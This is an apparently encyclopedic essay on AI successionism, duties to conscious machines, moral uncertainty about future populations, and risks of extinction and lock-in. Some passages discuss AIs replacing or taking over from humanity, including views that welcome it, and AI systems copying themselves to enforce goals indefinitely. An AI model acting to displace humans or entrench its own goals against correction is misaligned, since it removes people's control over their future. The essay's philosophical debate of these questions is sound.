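Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. He reasoned that no government or consensus controls humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

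Even if this argument is right about what will happen, it doesn't show that we should be glad of it, and Sutton grants that some of the possible outcomes are bad. The argument may also be wrong. Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government, though there was much less money in refrigerants than there is in AI.

In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls for us to meet this next step in the universe's development with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that it is up to us whether we see AIs as our offspring or are horrified by them, and that any change should be voluntary. But Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking an audience on another occasion whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, and it is difficult to see how that could be voluntary.

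Patel answered that kinship is not enough. He said that the Nazis were human, and that we would not happily hand power to a generation we expected to be like them. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their whole lives. Sutton wondered whether there are any values everyone could agree to teach.

Daniel Faggella, who organises events on what he calls a "worthy successor", supports artificial successors only conditionally. According to a WIRED article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. In *Richard Ngo*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". Someone who holds this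 view could still oppose every AI likely to be built soon. Some people at his events disagree with him. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that the former congressman Brad Carson told a symposium in New York that AI could just be a tool for us.

Critics of successionism reply that its supporters mistake a measure of value for value itself. If someone offered to replace a forest with plastic trees that were greener and more varied, we would suspect that they had missed what is good about forests. Likewise, a successor that greatly surpassed us in intelligence or complexity might have little of what makes our lives worth living. This is a good objection to maximising intelligence as such, but it does not refute Shiller, who wants successors that can fall in love and enjoy novels.

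Handing over control is also different from dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule us permanently. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave humans little room to govern themselves. That is a serious loss, but people could still have children, friends and long lives.

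Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label is too narrow. Many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. If everyone freely chose this transformation, nobody would have to die, although *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist. If some people refused and were displaced, they would have the same complaint whether posthumans or machines displaced them.

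Public remarks can be hard to classify. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. The comparison suggests that humans are only a preliminary stage, but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to us afterwards.

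### Partiality to humans

Shiller thinks our attachment to our own species resembles biases in favour of our own sex or race, and asks us to set it aside. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made the same complaint when he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between racism and favoring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Racists usually feel they must justify their preference with a further claim, such as that the people they despise are stupid, and the claim is false. But "she's a human being" seems to need no further claim to be a reason to help someone. Williams also denied that we should judge ourselves from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things would go better if they removed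 us. If a human agreed with them, he thought, we could reasonably ask whose side that person was on.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects us to welcome our own destruction. It is weaker against Shiller's gentle replacement, in which nobody attacks us and so there are no sides to take. Most of the humans who would miss out are merely possible people, and it is not obvious that we can owe them loyalty because they would have been human. But living people can be partial too. A couple may want a child who has her grandmother's laugh, and they do not wrong an artificial mind by having that child instead of creating it.

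Savulescu is more open to nonhuman successors. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, quotes him as writing that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Saving such lives and creating them are different choices. A woman who could rescue either her brother or a brilliant machine might reasonably choose her brother, even though the machine would be left to die, whereas if she chose not to create a machine, she would leave no one to die.

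Hanson argues that our partiality towards descendants should extend to future AIs. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones, and he argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. As he understands Darwinian theory, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist later, with or without DNA. By this definition, a novelist's descendants include the novels inspired by hers, and if you kick a pebble into others and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants too. Hanson adds that some descendants are more worth indulging than others, depending on factors such as how much they inherit from us and how little they hurt our other descendants.

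The definition may be useful in biology, but it is a poor basis for family loyalty because we can have the same relation to pebbles. Even if evolution disposed us to indulge such descendants, that would not show that we should. By Hanson's own standard, an AI that threatened our children would be much less worth indulging.

### What a transition would cost the living

Rueda considers successors that we might create by altering human genes. If these posthumans would live much better than we do, an impartial concern for welfare seems to favour creating them, and might even require us to let our species end for their sake. Rueda rejects the project for three reasons, which mostly apply to machines too.

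Many people would refuse to take part. Humans and posthumans would then live side by side, perhaps in great inequality or at war. Shiller's plan has a similar difficulty because it leaves everyone free to have human children. If even a small community kept having them, humanity would not die out. Shiller would have to accept humanity's survival or support the kind of pressure the plan rules out.

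The burden would also fall on people and animals who live before the benefits arrive, if they ever do. An asteroid or a nuclear war could prevent the benefits after several generations had funded the project instead of fighting poverty. This objection is weaker if artificial minds turn out to be cheap, or useful to living humans from the start.

Finally, we do not know what posthumans would value. A chimpanzee could not have guessed that its distant relatives would care about string quartets, and our plans for a posthuman utopia may be no better informed. Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their wellbeing and seek to replace themselves too. By the same reasoning, Shiller's artificial beings should make way if they can design something much better with little sacrifice, and so should whatever follows them. This may not be absurd, since parents make way for their children,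 but any one utopia would be very brief.

These objections make it doubtful that we could know in advance whether a transition would be voluntary and require little sacrifice, but they do not show that such a transition would be wrong.

Consent is a further problem. Almost everyone in this debate opposes killing people to make room for artificial successors, but a laboratory could also impose a risk of replacement on eight billion people without asking them. Sutton points out that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. That is true, but it is more naturally a complaint about those cases than a reason to treat AI the same way. A vote would help only to a degree, because a majority may decide matters such as whether to build a dam but may not decide that the minority should die.

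### Refusing to create a mind and mistreating one

If we never build conscious machines, we may pass up something valuable, but we probably wrong nobody.

Once a conscious machine exists, we can wrong it. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, although they disagree with him about nearly everything else. They write that they would feel betrayed if humans made machines that could think and feel, and then enslaved them.

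Suppose a company builds a conscious machine to do its accounts and works it so hard that its life is only just worth living. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the machine would not otherwise exist, any more than neglectful parents could. The case is harder to judge if the designers make the machine love accounting so much that it never wants to do anything else. The machine might not suffer, but we might still think that its makers had treated it as a tool.

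Creating such minds would give us duties to them, which is a reason for caution. A family that is out all day does nothing wrong by not getting a dog, but if it gets one, it has to care for it. Similarly, if a city ran a million conscious machines and then needed their electricity for its hospitals, switching them off permanently might be killing them. A city unprepared to face that choice would do better not to build them.

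## Deciding when unsure which minds count

If only people who actually exist count, a city does nothing wrong by never building conscious machines. On the total view, it may have passed up millions of good lives. The theories disagree similarly about human extinction and about the species that might follow us. Each has implications that are hard to believe, so a reasonable person will be unsure which is right, but the city still has to decide what to build.

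An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows how uncertainty can affect what we ought to do. A doctor can choose among three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will relieve it but not cure it. Of the other two, one is a cure and the other is fatal, and she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the drug that brings relief, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the safe drug is worth 90 and each of the others is worth 0 on average.

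Many philosophers would treat uncertainty about morality the same way. We find an option's *expected moral value* by multiplying its value on each moral theory by our *credence* in that theory (how confident we are that it is true) and adding up the results. Simply acting on the theory we find most likely can be reckless. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we are 51 per cent confident that a species of animal doesn't matter morally, and we could benefit a human very slightly by doing those animals enormous harm. If we acted on the most likely theory, we would go ahead despite our 49 per cent credence that the animals matter.

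### How large numbers take over

Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that when enough lives are at stake, ranking options by expected moral value tends to give the same order as the total view or a critical-level view, even if we think those views improbable.

One of their examples is a small sacrifice to make extinction less likely. Seven billion people are alive, and another seven billion would live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, which makes 70 trillion future people. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Extinction here means only that no later generations exist, so the living gain nothing from their sacrifice. The table measures value in whole lives' worth of welfare:

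| View | Cost to living people | Expected gain in future lives | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people count | 7 million | 0 | −7 million |
| Total view | 7 million | 700 million | +693 million |

If our credence is 1 per cent in the total view and 99 per cent in the other view, the sacrifice's expected loss and gain are equal, at 6.93 million each. With any more confidence in the total view, the sacrifice has the higher expected moral value. The loss stays the same however many people might live later, while the gain on the total view grows with their number. The possible gain or loss on the average view is limited, so the total view eventually outweighs that view too.

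The results are even more lopsided for space settlement. Greaves and Ord suppose that everyone alive accepts a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century, and that this leads to colonies on 100,000 planets. Each colony lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. A credence in the total view of about one in 100 million is then enough to favour settlement. If there were only ten colonies, each lasting a thousand years, the required credence would rise to about 2 per cent. These figures assume that the planets would otherwise stay empty.

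The total view doesn't always dominate expected moral value. If we split our credence between the total view and a critical-level view, expected moral value is the same as if we were certain of a single view with a critical level in between. With 80 per cent in the total view and 20 per cent in a view whose critical level is 6, the combined level is 1.2. Future lives at welfare level 5 then make the world better, but future lives at level 1 make it worse, and enough of them would outweigh everything else. Mogensen finds this somewhat disturbing. He knows of no plausible critical-level view with a level below zero, so this uncertainty can only raise the combined level. Most lives also probably fall well below the most plausible positive levels.

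Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes are incommensurate, such as Rabinowicz's version of neutrality. They also consider only axiologies, so their conclusions don't extend to directed duties, which are owed to someone in particular. Someone torn between the total view and Finneron-Burns's contractualism would need another way to weigh a better world against a wrong done to somebody.

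### Doubts about expected moral value

Adding up values from different theories requires a common unit, and there may not be one. Greaves and Ord compare four people whose welfare averages 50 with sixteen people whose welfare averages 25. The larger group's total is 200 higher and its average is 25 lower. If we give the total and average views equal credence, the larger group seems better by 100 − 12.5 = 87.5. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million doesn't change how it ranks populations, and it makes the smaller group seem far better.

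The two views in the table above agree about how good it is to cure a living woman's migraine and disagree only about who else counts, so benefits to living people are a natural shared unit. It is much less clear what unit the average view and a critical-level view could share.

Another approach rescales the theories so that each one's influence is proportional to our credence in it. William MacAskill and his co-authors would do this separately for each choice. Mogensen points out that when we have only two options, the stakes cannot then be higher on one theory than on another. In the example of the sacrifice, we would follow whichever view we found more likely, however far the gain exceeded the loss. That seems too strict, because someone who accepts the total view thinks that far more depends on human survival than on whether one couple have a third child, and this method does not account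 for the difference.

If we maximize expected moral value, very improbable theories can also determine what we should do. In the case known as *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name in return. However little you believe him, you can name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The same can happen when we are unsure which beings matter. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a very simple computer program has welfare, and that if it does, its life matters a thousandth as much as a human's. A quadrillion copies would then matter, in expectation, as much as a million people.

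Greaves and Ord reply that Pascal's mugging does not show that we should ignore all small chances. Homeowners sensibly insure against disasters with a chance well under 1 per cent, and Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer should probably give the total and critical-level views a combined credence of at least 1 per cent. They are less comfortable with the further implication that, however low our credence in these views, any population with wonderful lives has lower expected moral value than some enormous population with lives barely above the combined critical level. They concede that this looks more like the mugging and that we may need a different rule for extreme cases, but it is hard to say where those cases begin.

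Some philosophers think our moral doubts shouldn't affect what we do. On their view, what we ought to do depends on our evidence about ordinary facts, such as how fast a virus spreads, and on whichever moral theory is true, whether or not we believe it. Brian Weatherson argues that people who let moral doubt guide them care about doing right as such rather than about what makes acts right. Elizabeth Harman argues that if our moral beliefs determined what we ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't.

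Weatherson's complaint seems unfair to someone who hesitates to let humanity end because happy future lives might count, since that person may be thinking of those lives rather than of keeping a clean record. Telling people to follow the true theory doesn't help them if they don't know which theory is true, just as telling the doctor to prescribe the cure wouldn't help her. A harder problem is that we may also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, and then unsure how to handle that further uncertainty. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli replies that taking account of more of our doubts may still be better, even if we can never take account of them all.

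### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule for people who want to give extra weight to the bad outcomes of a gamble. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a number smaller than the probability of doing at least that well, such as the square of that probability. Suppose survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a utopia worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. With squared probabilities, its value is −100 + (0.49 × 200) = −2, so extinction is better under this rule.

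Richard Pettigrew argues that extinction can be better even when a good future is much more likely than a bad one. In his model, as Mogensen reports it, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and a long miserable one has a probability of one in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre or short futures. Squaring reduces the weight of the happy future to one in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one, so the miserable future dominates the calculation.

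Buchak thinks we should be cautious on behalf of future people because we should take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject. We can't ask future people what risks they would accept, so we should assume they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's own prospects. Somebody who may never exist has no welfare level in the outcomes where they don't exist, so we can't calculate their prospects.

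He also denies that extinction is a safe option. Wild animals would live on, and a hostile AI or another species might take our place. Our uncertainty about distant aliens matters too. Suppose we can gain 2 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of gaining 1 or 4. With squared probabilities, the gamble is worth only 1.75. Now suppose the rest of the universe contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, whatever we do. The certain gain now leads to an uncertain total, and the gamble is worth more (5.57 against 5.4). When Mogensen adds a vast and uncertain amount of alien welfare to Pettigrew's model, survival is better even if we raise the probabilities to the 21st power instead of squaring them. It would be strange, though, if the case for human survival depended on what happens in galaxies we will never see.

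Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute each step of the argument for extinction. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we are acting as their representatives, and no good reason to give the most cautious attitudes extra weight. Pettigrew imagines a lead hiker in bad weather who can't consult the others on the rope but knows that a few would want to turn back. Most people think the hiker should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the more natural explanation is a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty also explains why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking whether she likes to gamble.

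A version of the non-identity problem also arises when people differ in their attitudes to risk. A woman could have a child in her twenties, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child in her thirties, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The earlier child would grow up cautious, and the later one would love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Our choices about the future similarly affect which attitudes to risk later people will have.

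Finally, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even very cautious people shouldn't try to hasten extinction. Working against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming could make a miserable future less likely without ruling out a good one. And because most people want children, anyone trying to end humanity would probably have to use something like weapons or a hotter climate, which could leave survivors in misery. This is a strong practical argument, but it doesn't show that extinction would be bad if nobody brought it about. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that their arguments don't rule out that it might be better for humanity to end sooner than later.

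### If the survivors never recover

Even if every future life counts in full, preventing extinction may not be the top priority. When Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, he assumed that the survivors of the smaller war would recover. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests that assumption with standard population models.

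Suppose a pandemic kills half of humanity. Each survivor has twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages rise. What happens next depends on why people have children:

- **Resources limit the population.** The survivors have more to go round, so they raise more children until the population returns to its old level. This is the model of Thomas Malthus.
- **Families aim for a customary size.** The survivors have as many children each as they would have had anyway, so the population stays at half of what it would have been.
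- **Parents weigh children against their cost.** Higher wages make parents richer but also make time away from work more expensive. In this model, the main one economists use for modern birth rates, the final loss can be proportionally larger than the initial one.

If a war destroyed half the farms and factories as well as half the people, wages would stay the same. We would then have no reason, based on economic models, to expect more births, and the population would remain at half its former size permanently.

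If losses last in this way, they reverse Parfit's verdict. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would destroy 99 per cent of the future population, and killing the last 80 million people would destroy only the remaining 1 per cent.

Alexandrie and Eden also compare the value of preventing different disasters, assuming that governments already divide their money so that an extra pound saves as many present lives whichever disaster it helps prevent. Someone who cares about the long run should then compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all lives lost, present and future, by the percentage of present lives lost. The result is 1 both for extinction (100 ÷ 100) and for a war that permanently halves the population (50 ÷ 50). Even on Malthus's model, extinction isn't a unique case, because a permanent increase in natural resources would permanently increase the population.

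This still leaves preventing extinction as a priority, but one among several. The models would also have to hold for thousands of generations, which is a demanding assumption for any theory about why people have children. And if governments neglect the risk of extinction because voters find it far-fetched, an extra pound spent on preventing it may do more good than the calculation implies.

### Which future we survive into

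*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which tells anyone trying to do good impartially to maximise the chance of avoiding *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Suppose terrorists with engineered diseases pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its control over citizens would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government is worth 99 on average and accepting it is worth 95, yet Maxipok recommends accepting it.

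The rule would make sense if almost every possible future were either close to ideal or close to worthless. That might be so if any decent civilisation eventually discovered what is good and acted on it. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much each group controlled.

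Value might instead have a ceiling that any decent long future would come close to. If a hundred billion people were free, safe and wonderfully happy, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many tormented beings seems about ten times as bad. If only happiness has a limit, even a minuscule chance of a universe full of torment could make our survival bad on average, which would undermine the case for putting survival first.

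The paper's main concern is *lock-in*, in which a civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It estimates that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of themselves and checking that their goals had not changed. Settlers could hold a star system for ever if the distances made defence much easier than attack. Early decisions about the rights of digital minds, or about who may claim other planets, might then last as long as civilisation does. The paper suggests delaying such decisions with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and with treaties on digital rights that lapse unless governments renew them.

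No government has lasted even ten thousand years, so the argument that one could become permanent depends on what future technology might do. But these measures would be sensible even if lock-in were unlikely, because a rule that lasted only a few centuries could still affect a great many minds.

### Keeping options open

If we don't know whether our future would be good, or what we owe to other minds, we can survive, learn more and decide later. Extinction would take that choice away. Suppose our future has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth −100. Survival is then worth −20 on average. If later people would always recognise a bad future and end it, for a value of 0, survival is worth 40. If they would do so half the time, it is worth 10, and if only a quarter of the time, −5. The argument depends on whether later people would act on what they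 learned.

The same reasoning for keeping options open applies to minds that aren't ours. If we leave a planet of microbes alone, we can still settle it in a thousand years, but if we cover it with cities, we can't restore the evolution we interrupted. A laboratory that decides not to build conscious machines can still build them later, but it can't easily undo the decision to build them once they exist. And if our descendants conclude that they should make way for another species, such as raccoons, they will have hundreds of millions of years to do so. Keeping options open is therefore a reason for humans to survive without filling every planet we can reach.

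Oddly, people who are averse to risk may not want the extra options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilisations on our planet and a nearby one will either both become utopias or both become dystopias, with the same 70 and 30 per cent chances as before. Under the rule with squared probabilities, neither civilisation is worth the risk. If we die out now, the gamble on the other planet still goes ahead, and the result is worth −2. If we wait, there is an even chance that we will find a way to prevent civilisation there before we die out. Waiting seems to bring only an advantage, yet the rule values it at −15.5, because adding a middle outcome, in which neither civilisation exists, reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. This seems to count against the rule more than against waiting.

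A more serious doubt is whether later people will be able to choose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them. They therefore tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

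Competition among digital minds could have similar results. Minds that worked harder might make more copies of themselves, and consciousness might even disappear if it didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who devoted all their resources to reproducing might crowd out those who wanted anything else. By the time anyone knew enough to decide what we owe to other minds, the beings in charge might not care about the question.

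Assadi finds it hard to see how we could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, very strong cooperation among rivals, or defences so good that each group could ignore the competition. If nothing else would work, and each of these has an even chance of arising when the ones before it don't, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight. Such a future need not be bad. Farming eventually led to hospitals and libraries, although nobody planned them. But we can't count on later people's wisdom to make the future good if they don't control it.

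Each way of avoiding an evolutionary future has dangers. A world government could end the competition but then make its own mistakes permanent, as in the example from *Beyond Existential Risk*. Strong defences would let each group live as it chose, but nobody could stop a group that tortured the minds it had built.
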